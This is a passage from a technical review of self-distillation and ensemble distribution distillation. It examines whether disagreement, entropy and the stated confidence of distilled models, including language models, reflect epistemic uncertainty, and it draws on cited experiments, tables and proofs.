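If each member keeps its own noisy copy of the labels, as in Osband and colleagues' recipe for drawing members from a posterior, the labels no longer cancel. In the limit, the members' predictions retain 69% and 20% of the differences between their labels, compared with 90% and 50% after a single fit. Some disagreement survives because the engineer supplies it again in every round through the noisy labels.

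### Lower test error without new knowledge

Shrinkage can also improve predictions, because a model trained on noisy labels fits some patterns that aren't there, and shrinkage weakens them. Several recent papers prove that self-distillation can lower test error in this way.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, give the most general guarantee. Their student learns from a mixture with weight ξ on the teacher's predictions and 1 − ξ on the true labels, and ξ may be negative or greater than 1. Let R(λ) be the teacher's test error at penalty λ, R′(λ) its slope, and D the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained on them alone. With the best ξ, the student's test error is

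R(λ) − (λ²/4) · R′(λ)² / D.

The student therefore has a lower test error than the teacher whenever the slope isn't zero, that is, when a small change in the penalty would have changed the teacher's test error. This result requires almost no assumptions about the data and holds even if the test inputs come from a different distribution. It doesn't hold for a student trained only on the teacher's predictions, which can do worse than the teacher.

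The best ξ is positive if the teacher's penalty was too small and negative if it was too large. A negative ξ pushes the student away from the more heavily shrunk predictions, which undoes part of the shrinkage. The table shows the effect on an ensemble whose members have separately noisy labels and all use the same ξ and a penalty of 1. Each figure is the share of a difference in labels that remains in the predictions.

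| Predictor | d = 9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ξ = 0) | 90% | 50% |
| Student of the teacher's predictions alone (ξ = 1) | 81% | 25% |
| Student with a weight of −1 on the teacher | 99% | 75% |

Self-distillation can thus improve accuracy while reducing disagreement in one ensemble and increasing disagreement in another. The members have the same labels in both cases. Lower disagreement therefore does not reliably indicate more knowledge.

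Dang and colleagues interpret the gain as a correction for a badly chosen penalty that takes little computation. At the teacher's best penalty, the slope is zero and the student gains nothing. A student of another teacher may still do better than the best teacher, as happened on two of their four real datasets (blog comments and air quality).

They also compared students that reuse the teacher's inputs with students that receive an equal number of fresh unlabelled ones. In a simplified setting with very large datasets, where the inputs vary equally in all directions, they proved that fresh inputs never do better than reused ones. They found this somewhat counterintuitive, and left open what happens when there are far more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. The result fits the information argument, because the teacher's predictions on new inputs add no information about the true labels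 beyond what the teacher already had.

More rounds of self-distillation give finer control over the shrinkage. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) considers all methods that split the data into principal directions and rescale each according to its variance. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, ordinary ridge regression is the best of these methods, so self-distillation has no advantage. If s directions stand out with different strengths, s rounds of self-distillation achieve the best possible test error, but fewer do not.

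These rounds mix in true labels, and each has its own penalty. All but one of the optimal penalties are negative, so this is very different from training a model only on its own output. The optimal rescaling depends on how strongly the outcome varies along each direction, which is a fact about the world. Lecoiu and colleagues estimate the settings from the labelled data, so the information comes from that data and the repeated rounds are only a flexible way to apply it.

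The gains can be large. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) construct regression problems with r informative input directions, where the true rule uses only the strongest one. Ridge regression fits noise in all r directions, and its error beyond the unavoidable noise is at least 0.98·rγ²/n, where γ² is the variance of the label noise and n is the number of examples. Repeated self-distillation with well-chosen label weights reduces this excess error nearly r-fold, to at most γ²/n. On real regression tasks, they report that it reduces test error by up to 47%.

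Pareek and colleagues trace the theoretical gain mainly to lower variance, meaning that the predictions would change less if the label noise took different values. This variance is the disagreement among ensemble members trained on labels with independent noise, so disagreement and error fall together here. This depends on the true rule not using the directions that self-distillation suppressed.

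Suppose two ensemble members estimate the strength of a pattern with d = 1, one as 1.4 and the other as 0.6. If each then goes through three rounds of self-distillation with c = 1, both estimates shrink to an eighth of their size.

| | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.175 and 0.075 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Average squared error if the true strength is 0 | 1.16 | 0.018 |
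| Average squared error if the true strength is 1 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The disagreement falls by a factor of 64 whether the true strength is 0 or 1, but the error almost disappears in one case and becomes nearly five times as large in the other. An engineer who sees only the members' predictions can't tell which has happened.

Pareek and colleagues choose their mixing weights by the error on a separate validation set, so their method uses information from the validation labels that the teacher lacked. Checking the students' predictions against the same labels could show whether their smaller spread still matches their errors.

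## Experiments on students of a single teacher

Researchers have measured the uncertainty of distilled networks in three ways. Some measure how much the predictions of several students disagree. Others compute the entropy of one student's output probabilities. If the student is a language model, researchers can also ask it to state its confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and compare the stated values with how often its answers are right.

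These measures can give very different results for the same models. Suppose twenty identical language models predict a coin toss. Each outputs "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, followed by a stated confidence of 99%. The models' disagreement is zero, their entropy is 1 bit and their stated confidence is 99%.

### Disagreement between students

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer biomedical questions. They then distilled it into several copies of DistilGPT2, an even smaller model. The students were already pretrained, so Cui and Pei could start them all from the same weights and vary one source of randomness at a time.

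Twenty students with the same starting weights and the same teacher answers ended up with nearly identical output distributions. In another test, Cui and Pei kept the teacher's answers fixed but added a little noise to each student's starting weights. The students then resembled the teacher less and varied much more. Noise of 1% to 5% was enough to change the final value of a weight they tracked through training. Cui and Pei conclude that distillation pulls students towards the teacher too weakly to cancel differences in their starting weights.

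This variation comes from noise that the researchers added, not from anything the teacher failed to learn. It could still be larger on questions the teacher had not learned, since in the linear model the same random starting weights caused disagreement only where the transfer set did not determine the answer. Cui and Pei did not compare the variation with the teacher's errors, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

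The measure of variation is also indirect. It is the variance, across students, of the similarity between each student's answer and the teacher's. If the teacher answers "Canberra" and two students answer "Sydney" and "Melbourne", the two similarities could be equal, and the variance would be zero even though the students disagree.

A simpler experiment, on Boston house prices, gives clearer evidence. Cui and Pei gave each student its own random resample of the data, as in bagging, and changed nothing else between students. Some students were trained on the true prices and others on a teacher's predictions. Linear students trained on the true prices disagreed, and their variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size. The variance was exactly zero for those trained on the teacher's predictions. If the teacher has learned the rule 2x + 1, for example, all its predictions lie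 on that line, and any two of them at different inputs are enough to recover it.

Resampling the true prices showed how much a fitted line depends on which houses are in the data. Resampling the teacher's predictions could not show this, because the teacher had already been fitted to one set of houses. When small neural networks replaced the linear models, students trained on the teacher's predictions did vary, but with small samples they varied less than students trained on the true prices.

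Linear students of the teacher also disagree if its predictions are noisy. When Cui and Pei added noise to the teacher's predictions, the variance between students grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. Averaging k noisy predictions for each house before training divides the variance between students by k. The averaging adds no information about house prices, so the disagreement it removes did not reflect ignorance about those prices.

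Sampling answers from a language model adds noise in a similar way. Suppose a teacher correctly gives the familiar coin a 50% chance of heads, and each student fits a single sampled toss perfectly. Half the students become certain of heads and half of tails, which gives 1 bit of disagreement even though the teacher's uncertainty was entirely aleatoric. More generally, if averaging the students recovers the teacher's distribution, their disagreement equals the average entropy they lose relative to the teacher.

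This could explain the two main findings on language models, that students trained on one sampled answer per question had narrower output distributions than their teacher, and that separately trained students still differed. But some results don't fit. A higher teacher temperature should have increased the variation between students that started from the same weights, and it did not. Giving students five sampled answers per question instead of one should have reduced the variation, but it went from 0.015 to 0.017, although the students' answers did become more similar to the correct ones. Cui and Pei's claim that extra answers make students more consistent therefore holds for their regression experiments but not for these language models.

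### Earlier work on differences between students

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues had already found that students often fail to match their teacher's predictions, even when they have the capacity to do so. By the formula in the previous section, students that copy imperfectly can disagree with one another, but they won't if they all make the same errors.

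Furlanello and colleagues got better results by averaging the predictions of several generations of born-again networks. This is indirect evidence that students differ, since averaging identical predictions would have changed nothing. However, those students also learned from the true labels.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a theory of where such differences come from. Suppose a network can recognise a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. The random starting weights influence which of these features it learns. A student with a new seed can learn features of its own and also pick up the teacher's features from the soft targets, so self-distillation works somewhat like combining two networks. On this account, some of the variation between students reflects useful features they found separately.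 But they all receive the same information from the teacher, so one would expect them to differ less than networks trained without it.

In the regression tests with a noisy teacher, the remaining variation therefore measures the noise in the teacher's outputs, while in the test with noisy starting weights it measures how sensitive training is to the starting point. None of these experiments compares the students' disagreement with the teacher's errors or with the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble, so none can show that the students' disagreement also reflects the teacher's epistemic uncertainty.

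### The entropy of one student

Cui and Pei also trained classifiers on hard labels, which contain only the teacher's most probable class. If a teacher predicts 60% for one class and 40% for another, the student's target is the first class. The table compares teachers and students on test data. "Linear" means logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Entropies are in nats.

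| Data and model | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Teacher entropy | Student entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, linear | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0.188 | 0.179 |
| Forest types, linear | 71.8% | 71.7% | 0.800 | 0.408 |
| Forest types, neural network | 81.0% | 79.3% | 0.459 | 0.221 |
| Larger digit images, neural network | 97.0% | 96.5% | 0.027 | 0.035 |

Cui and Pei conclude that students largely preserve their teacher's entropy, because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap. But those ranges show how much entropy varies between test examples, not how precisely the averages are known. With 10,000 test examples, each average for the forest data has a standard error of about 0.003, so the drop from 0.800 for the teacher to 0.408 for the linear student is far too large to be chance. The two models were about equally accurate.

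When students learn from a teacher's full probabilities, their entropy also depends on how the loss measures the difference between two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL = sum of p log(p/q), reverse KL = sum of q log(q/p),

where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q the student's. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for nearly ruling out a token that the teacher considers possible. Reverse KL heavily penalises it for choosing a token that the teacher nearly rules out.

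The two directions have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, but different optima if it can't. Suppose a student can't tell two drawings apart and has to give both the same prediction, while its teacher gives them different predictions. For each direction, the table shows the student's prediction that minimises the divergence averaged over the two drawings.

| Prediction | Rabbit | Duck | Cat | Entropy in bits |
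|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first drawing | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| Teacher, second drawing | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Student with forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Student with reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

A student trained with forward KL learns the plain average of the teacher's predictions for the two drawings. A student trained with reverse KL learns their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, which favours the one answer that has high probability under the teacher for both drawings. The students have the same teacher and neither can distinguish the drawings, but the forward KL student has more entropy than the teacher and the reverse KL student has less.

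Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the increase under forward KL is general. For a student with an ordinary softmax output layer whose training has converged,

average student entropy = average teacher entropy + average forward KL.

In the example, this is 1.07 + 0.43 = 1.50. The proof takes three steps:

1. The student's log probability for a token is the token's score minus a normalising term that is the same for every token.
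2. At the optimum, multiplying all scores by a number very close to 1 does not change the loss to first order. This requires the average score to be the same whether we weight tokens by the teacher's probabilities or by the student's.
3. The student's average log probability is then also the same under both weightings. With the sign reversed, it is the student's entropy under its own probabilities and its cross-entropy under the teacher's. Cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

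Reverse KL has no equally general rule. It usually lowers entropy, but in the simulations it raised entropy when the teacher's predictions were very spread out or the student had too many contexts to learn.

The result also covers ordinary training on text, where the implicit teacher is the distribution of the text. A model's average entropy should then equal its average loss on the training data. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for the OLMo 2 language models on the data each was last trained on. After fine-tuning, the equality no longer held on the original pretraining data, so a model's average entropy can be a poor guide to its average loss on data other than its most recent training data.

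### Entropy collapse in self-distillation

The choice of divergence matters more when a model teaches itself repeatedly. Zucchet and Linderman fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The teacher was a version of the same model whose input also included a successful attempt at each question. This extra information generally gives the teacher's predictions lower entropy than the student's, so matching the teacher lowers the student's entropy. The teacher's weights follow the student's, so the next teacher starts with lower entropy and the reduction can compound.

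The student's entropy collapsed with reverse KL. With a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL, entropy stayed stable when the teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's, but collapsed when the teacher always used the student's current weights. The choice of divergence thus strongly influences whether entropy collapses, but how quickly the teacher changes also matters.

The chemistry results come from one training run per setting. Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern in three runs per setting with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems. In a longer test of 500 steps, with one run per setting, only pure forward KL left the model with more entropy than it started with.

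As long as entropy did not collapse, accuracy on the chemistry questions differed by only a few percentage points between training settings. Lower entropy was therefore often an effect of the training setting rather than a sign of greater knowledge.

If the teacher lacked the extra information, a student that starts with the teacher's weights would have nothing to learn from its full probabilities, whichever divergence the engineer chose. These experiments therefore show what happens when a model learns from a better-informed version of itself, rather than only from its own predictions.

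### Stated confidence

A teacher that has read the solution has good reason to be confident, but its student has to answer without the solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the confidence that models state after their answers. They tested two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. The SDFT teacher reads a demonstration, and the SDPO teacher reads feedback, such as a successful attempt. Each cell in the table gives the model's average stated confidence, followed by its accuracy.

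| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7% / 31.0% | 97.2% / 49.1% | 93.5% / 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% / 64.7% | 99.6% / 67.6% | 97.3% / 66.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1% / 33.8% | 88.2% / 45.2% | 94.9% / 63.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% / 54.4% | 98.1% / 67.6% | 98.5% / 68.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. They nevertheless say that self-distillation made overconfidence worse. The models were badly overconfident before self-distillation, and their confidence remained well above their accuracy afterward.

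Stated confidence can also become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured how often the correct one had strictly higher confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fell from 40% to 8.5% after SDFT. The average stated confidence was then 99.6%, so many answers were probably tied, and ties counted as failures. In the other three combinations of model and task, the figure rose in two and fell from 49% to 40% in the third.

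One remedy is to replace the confidence in the training targets with the student's measured success rate. The student answers each question several times without extra help, and the share of answers that a checker marks correct becomes the target confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this lowered the average stated confidence after SDFT to 69.9%, within a point of the accuracy. The correction relies on the checker, so it doesn't show that a model can learn its own error rate from its predictions alone. It worked less well elsewhere, leaving Olmo-3-7B 23 points overconfident on science questions after SDPO.

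### Expressions of doubt in mathematics

A language model can also express doubt while it reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues counted ten words that often mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 difficult mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer. When it could read a full solution, it used 8.8, and its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

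To see what a student learns from such answers, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. They trained one version on answers the model wrote without help and another on answers it wrote with access to the solution. The table gives accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
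| Trained on its unaided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Trained on its solution-guided answers | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on unaided answers changed accuracy only slightly. It is the closest case here to a model learning from its own predictions, although selecting the correct answers added outside information. The large losses in accuracy came from imitating a model that was given the solution.

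Expressing doubt seems to help the model notice mistakes and try another approach, which would explain why losing this habit hurts. But the solution-guided answers were also much shorter and relied on information missing from the prompt, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this more directly by fine-tuning four models on 800 of their own reasoning texts, generated with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four then did worse on AIME24. The same DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 30%, and Qwen3-14B-Base fell from 16.7% to 10%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the first drop is six problems and the second is two.

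The same loss of doubt is not necessarily harmful in other subjects. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. They attribute the difference partly to how varied the problems are, since a concise, confident style can work on a narrow set of tasks but fail on unfamiliar ones.

These word counts describe how a model writes, not how likely its answer is to be wrong. The experiments also don't compare several students, so a loss of expressed doubt is not evidence that students have stopped disagreeing with each other.

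### Self-distilled ensembles that estimate uncertainty well

One earlier experiment seems to contradict the claim, because self-distillation improved uncertainty estimates. In *Iterative Distillation for Better Uncertainty Estimates in Multitask Emotion Recognition*, Deng, Wu and Shi (2021) trained several networks from different random starting weights to recognise emotions in videos of faces, then averaged their predictions. A new group of students, also with different starting weights, learned from these averages. The students' averaged predictions then became the targets for the next generation.

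Deng and colleagues report that the resulting uncertainty estimates were more reliable than those from Monte Carlo dropout or from temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's softmax temperature on separate data. A single student was enough for reliable estimates on faces, but the researchers used an ensemble of students to detect images that did not show faces.

This is compatible with the claim about one model, because the first teacher was an ensemble. Its averaged predictions contained information from several separately trained networks, which a single teacher could not have provided. The students also started from different random weights. Images without faces were not in the transfer set, so training did not directly push the students to agree on them.

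The estimates for faces could also improve because predictions become more accurate, even if the students disagree no more than before. Deng and colleagues judged the estimates by the probability that the networks gave to the correct labels, or by the size of the networks' errors, and both scores improve with accuracy. Most training examples also had only one of three kinds of emotion label, and the teachers' predictions filled in the rest.

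Their measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the output, which for an ensemble includes the students' average entropy as well as their disagreement. Success at detecting images without faces therefore doesn't show how much the disagreement contributed.

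## Storing an ensemble's spread in one model

A student trained on an ensemble's averaged prediction loses the members' disagreement, because many different ensembles have the same average. Showing the student each member's prediction in turn does not help. If member m gives class k a probability of pₘₖ, and the student gives it qₖ, the student's average loss on the input is

−(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log qₖ = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log qₖ.

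The members' predictions enter only through their average p̄, so the best q is p̄ either way.

A single network can store an ensemble's spread if it has an output for the spread and a suitable target to train that output on. Ordinary distillation doesn't provide such a target. In the two-weight linear ensemble trained on the input (1, 0) with target 2, a member whose second weight is w₂ predicts 2a + b·w₂ at the query (a, b). A single model that outputs 2a and b therefore contains the whole ensemble. The first output is the average of the members' predictions, and the second, multiplied by the standard deviation of the initial weights, is the standard deviation of those predictions.

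### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution

Malinin and colleagues proposed such a target for classifiers and called the method ensemble distribution distillation. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities, which has one positive parameter αₖ per class, with sum α₀. For two classes, α = (50, 50) and α = (0.5, 0.5) both give an average prediction of 50%. The first means that nearly all members predict something close to 50%, while the second means that most predict something close to 0% or 100%.

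The method has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble and record every member's probabilities, separately, for each input in the transfer set.
2. Build a student that outputs a score zₖ for each class, and set αₖ = exp(zₖ).
3. Train the student to give high density to the recorded predictions, by minimising the average of −ln Dir(pₘ; α) over members and inputs.
4. For a new input, run the student once. The averaged prediction is αₖ/α₀, and the disagreement is the entropy of that average minus the expected entropy of a prediction drawn from the Dirichlet.

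The expected entropy has an exact formula. In nats it is

Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) · [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, available in any numerical library. The student needs no more weights than an ordinary classifier. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax, so an ordinary classifier makes no use of the overall level of its scores. The Dirichlet student stores the spread in that level.

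How much of the disagreement a Dirichlet preserves depends on how the members' predictions are spread. If two members predict 60% and 40% heads, the best-fitting parameters are about (12.5, 12.5), and the formula gives 0.03 bits, the same as the ensemble. For the pair that predicts 95% and 5%, the parameters are about (0.43, 0.43), and the formula gives 0.48 bits instead of 0.71. A Dirichlet can't represent two opposed predictions without also giving some weight to the predictions between them.

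### Results against the original ensemble

Malinin and colleagues first tried the method on points from three noisy spirals, with an ensemble of 100 small networks. Near the training points, the student separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Farther away, its epistemic uncertainty was low in some places where the ensemble disagreed. They fixed this by adding a ring of distant, unlabelled points to the transfer set, along with the ensemble's predictions for them. The transfer set determines where the student behaves like its source, as it does for students of a single teacher.

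They then used ensembles of 100 image classifiers. The table shows how well different estimates separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, measured by AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small labelled photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. Entropy is the only estimate available for the single network and the ordinary student, while the other columns use disagreement. For the last column, they added images from another dataset to the transfer set.

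| Trained on / unfamiliar images | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary student | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 81.7 | 68.5 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
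| TinyImageNet / LSUN | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

The ordinary student learned from the same 100 networks, but it did worse on the first four tests than a single network trained without an ensemble. The Dirichlet student recovered most of the ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-100. Its stored disagreement also scored higher there than the entropy of its averaged prediction (83.8 against 80.6 on LSUN), so it had stored information that the average doesn't contain.

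On unfamiliar images, the student's estimates of both kinds of uncertainty were higher than the ensemble's. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the Dirichlet and to the loss, which works like forward KL and so encourages distributions that are too wide. The student still ranked the images almost as well as the ensemble did, but an engineer can't assume that a threshold set on the ensemble's disagreement will suit the student.

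### Too many classes

This loss stops working when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the failure to the gradient. For one input, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score zₖ is

αₖ · [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − average of ln pₘₖ].

With 1,000 classes, every α equal to 1 at the start of training, and a target that gives the right class 99.99%, the derivative has a magnitude of about 7.5 for the right class and about 8.6 for each of the 999 others. With ordinary cross-entropy, the figures are 0.999 and 0.001. The Dirichlet student is therefore trained mostly to match the exact values of hundreds of negligible probabilities, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Ryabinin and colleagues could not get this version to start converging on either of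 the two tasks below.

Their remedy first summarises the members by a proxy Dirichlet, which has the ensemble's average prediction and a sum of

β₀ = (K − 1) / (2D),

where K is the number of classes and D is the average KL divergence, in nats, from the averaged prediction to the members' predictions. The more the members disagree, the smaller β₀ becomes. They add 1 to every parameter for stability, then train the student to match the proxy under reverse KL. Forward KL has the same gradient problem as the original loss.

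They used this target to distill ten English-to-German translation models, which choose each token from a vocabulary of 40,000. The unfamiliar inputs were English sentences with shuffled words, transcripts of speech, and sentences in German or French. The table gives AUROC in percent. Disagreement here is a close variant of mutual information.

| Unfamiliar input | Single model, entropy | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, disagreement | Student, disagreement |
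|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 80.7 | 83.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Speech transcripts | 73.7 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| German | 32.8 | 39.5 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| French | 27.1 | 25.0 | 73.6 | 60.1 |

The strongest evidence that one model can store an ensemble's disagreement comes from comparing English sentences with German and French ones. The models' entropy was lower on the German and French sentences, so it was worse than chance at flagging them. The student's stored disagreement still did better than chance, although its margin over chance was about a third smaller than the ensemble's in German and less than half the ensemble's in French.

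The student did less well on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and an ensemble of ten large image classifiers. On ImageNet-O, the hardest set of unfamiliar images, the ensemble's disagreement scored 62.7% and the student's only 53.2%. Ryabinin and colleagues also computed the proxy Dirichlet directly from the ensemble's predictions on the test images, and it scored 62.9%. The Dirichlet summary therefore preserved the ranking, but the student failed to predict that summary for images outside its transfer set.

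### Members that agree on the transfer set

A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, and when the members of an ensemble all do so, they give nearly the same predictions on those examples. In the linear model, the disagreement at a training input is exactly zero. If the transfer set is the training set, as it often is, the student's targets contain hardly any spread, and the student cannot learn from them that the members disagree on other inputs.

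In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) addressed this by changing the inputs. They pick one member at random and a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, then compute which small change to the image would most increase the weighted sum of that member's probabilities. They move the image a very short step in that direction and run all members on the result. The same step tends to change different members' predictions in different ways, which reveals differences that did not show on the original image. Ordinary random noise had almost no such effect, since most random changes to an image barely change a classifier's predictions.

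Their student is a single network with several subnetworks, each of which copies one member. The subnetworks share most of their weights, and each rescales them with a small set of its own. On CIFAR-100, a student of four members had 36.6 million weights against the ensemble's 146 million. Nam and colleagues scored it by the number of separately trained networks whose average would predict equally well:

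| Student of a four-member ensemble | Accuracy | Equivalent number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | 80.3% | 1.4 |
| Distilled on the original images | 80.5% | 1.6 |
| Distilled on images with random noise | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Distilled on images chosen to restore differences | 81.9% | 3.3 |

The four-member ensemble reached 82.5%. On CIFAR-10, the chosen images raised the equivalent number only from 2.0 to 2.5 and left accuracy about the same. More disagreement does not always help. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on images altered to make a member misclassify them reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for one trained on unaltered images.

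Nam and colleagues confirmed that their subnetworks disagreed more on the test images. For images of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, they compared only the entropy of the averaged predictions, and the CIFAR-100 student nearly matched the ensemble (2.07 nats against 2.09). This comparison doesn't show how much of the student's entropy came from disagreement. The altered images also lie very close to the training images, so the student learns how the members begin to diverge and has to extrapolate to images farther away.

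### Latent factors

A Dirichlet student describes the spread at each input separately. An ensemble contains more information, because a member that predicts a high value at one input may tend to do so at another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, store these connections as well. They treat every member as a random draw from

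f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)·Z,

where Z is a list of q independent standard normal numbers, drawn once per member. A single student network outputs μ(x) and the q numbers in Φ(x). The variance at x is then ‖Φ(x)‖², and the covariance between the predictions at x and x′ is Φ(x)·Φ(x′). The two-output model at the start of this section is an exact example with q = 1. For classifiers, they apply the same idea to the scores before the softmax.

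Nobody knows which Z belongs to which member, so training alternates between estimating the Z's for the current network and improving the network for the current Z's. Park and colleagues recommend validation data as the transfer set, because the student is more accurate near its transfer inputs and these should resemble the inputs it will receive in use. Validation data also help because the members were not trained to agree on them.

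The next table compares the method with Ryabinin and colleagues' proxy target and with an ensemble of separately distilled small networks. Log loss is lower when the averaged prediction gives more probability to the right class. Calibration error measures the gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions are right.

| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
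| Original ensemble | 81.4% | 0.72 | 1.4% |
| Latent factor student | 79.7% | 0.90 | 9.5% |
| Small networks, one per member | 79.3% | 1.04 | 12.9% |
| Proxy Dirichlet student | 67.6% | 1.24 | 7.4% |

Park and colleagues say that their method consistently beats the alternatives, including on calibration, but in their own results the proxy Dirichlet student has a lower calibration error than their method on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. That student's accuracy is so low that few engineers would choose it. All three measures assess the averaged prediction, so they provide little evidence about whether the student's disagreement is high on the same inputs as the ensemble's.

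### A negative result on encrypted traffic

Most of these tests come from people proposing a method. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, proposed no new method and fixed the design before looking at any test results. The task was to identify which of 102 web services had produced a stream of encrypted data, and to detect streams from any other service. The teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million weights in total, and the students had about 101,000. One group of students learned from the five members through the proxy Dirichlet target, because the original loss was unstable in a pilot.

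Abbasi reports that the results for distribution distillation contradicted earlier claims that such students match or exceed their ensembles. More generally, distillation detected unknown services no better than the alternative that took the least computation, which was to train the same small network directly on the labels and adjust its softmax temperature. One of the two detection scores was the highest class probability, which ignores the stored spread. The other, the energy score, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated outputs. In Ryabinin and colleagues' design, this score increases with α₀, so it should have benefited from any useful spread the student had stored.

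The study also shows that a confident teacher can pass on little to its student. The teachers were about 96% accurate, and at a temperature of 1 their targets were almost the same as plain labels. On the validation data, students trained on these targets were indistinguishable from students trained without a teacher. At a temperature of 4, a student's scores shifted towards those of its own teacher, including where the teacher was weak.

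The students were 112 times smaller than the ensemble, so they may have lacked the capacity to store its spread. The comparison also depends on the score used. The energy score had shown no difference between the ensemble and the directly trained student, but in a later, exploratory analysis, the ensemble led by 0.073 in AUROC with a detector based on the networks' internal features. A student distilled at the higher temperature recovered most of that lead. Label smoothing, which shifts a little of each label's probability to the other classes and needs no teacher, recovered even more.

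### Why labels alone are not enough

All of these methods first require an ensemble. Training one network with a Dirichlet output on ordinary labels would take less computation, but the loss would have to favor outputs that accurately represent the network's epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss does this in the way that proper scoring rules favor probabilities matching a forecaster's beliefs.

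Suppose two forecasters must each report a distribution over a coin's bias, and each receives a penalty that depends on the report and on one toss. The first is sure that the coin is fair. The second thinks it has either two heads or two tails, each with probability ½. If a report's penalty is *a* for heads and *b* for tails, both forecasters expect a penalty of (*a* + *b*)/2, because both give heads a probability of ½. This holds for every report, so any report that minimizes one forecaster's expected penalty also minimizes the other's. Their honest reports differ, so no penalty rule can make both forecasters strictly prefer to report honestly.

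The log loss averaged over all the biases in the report is lowest when the report puts all its weight on a bias of 50%, which leaves no disagreement. Taking the log loss of the average bias instead makes every report with an average of 50% equally good, so the spread depends on the training procedure rather than the data.

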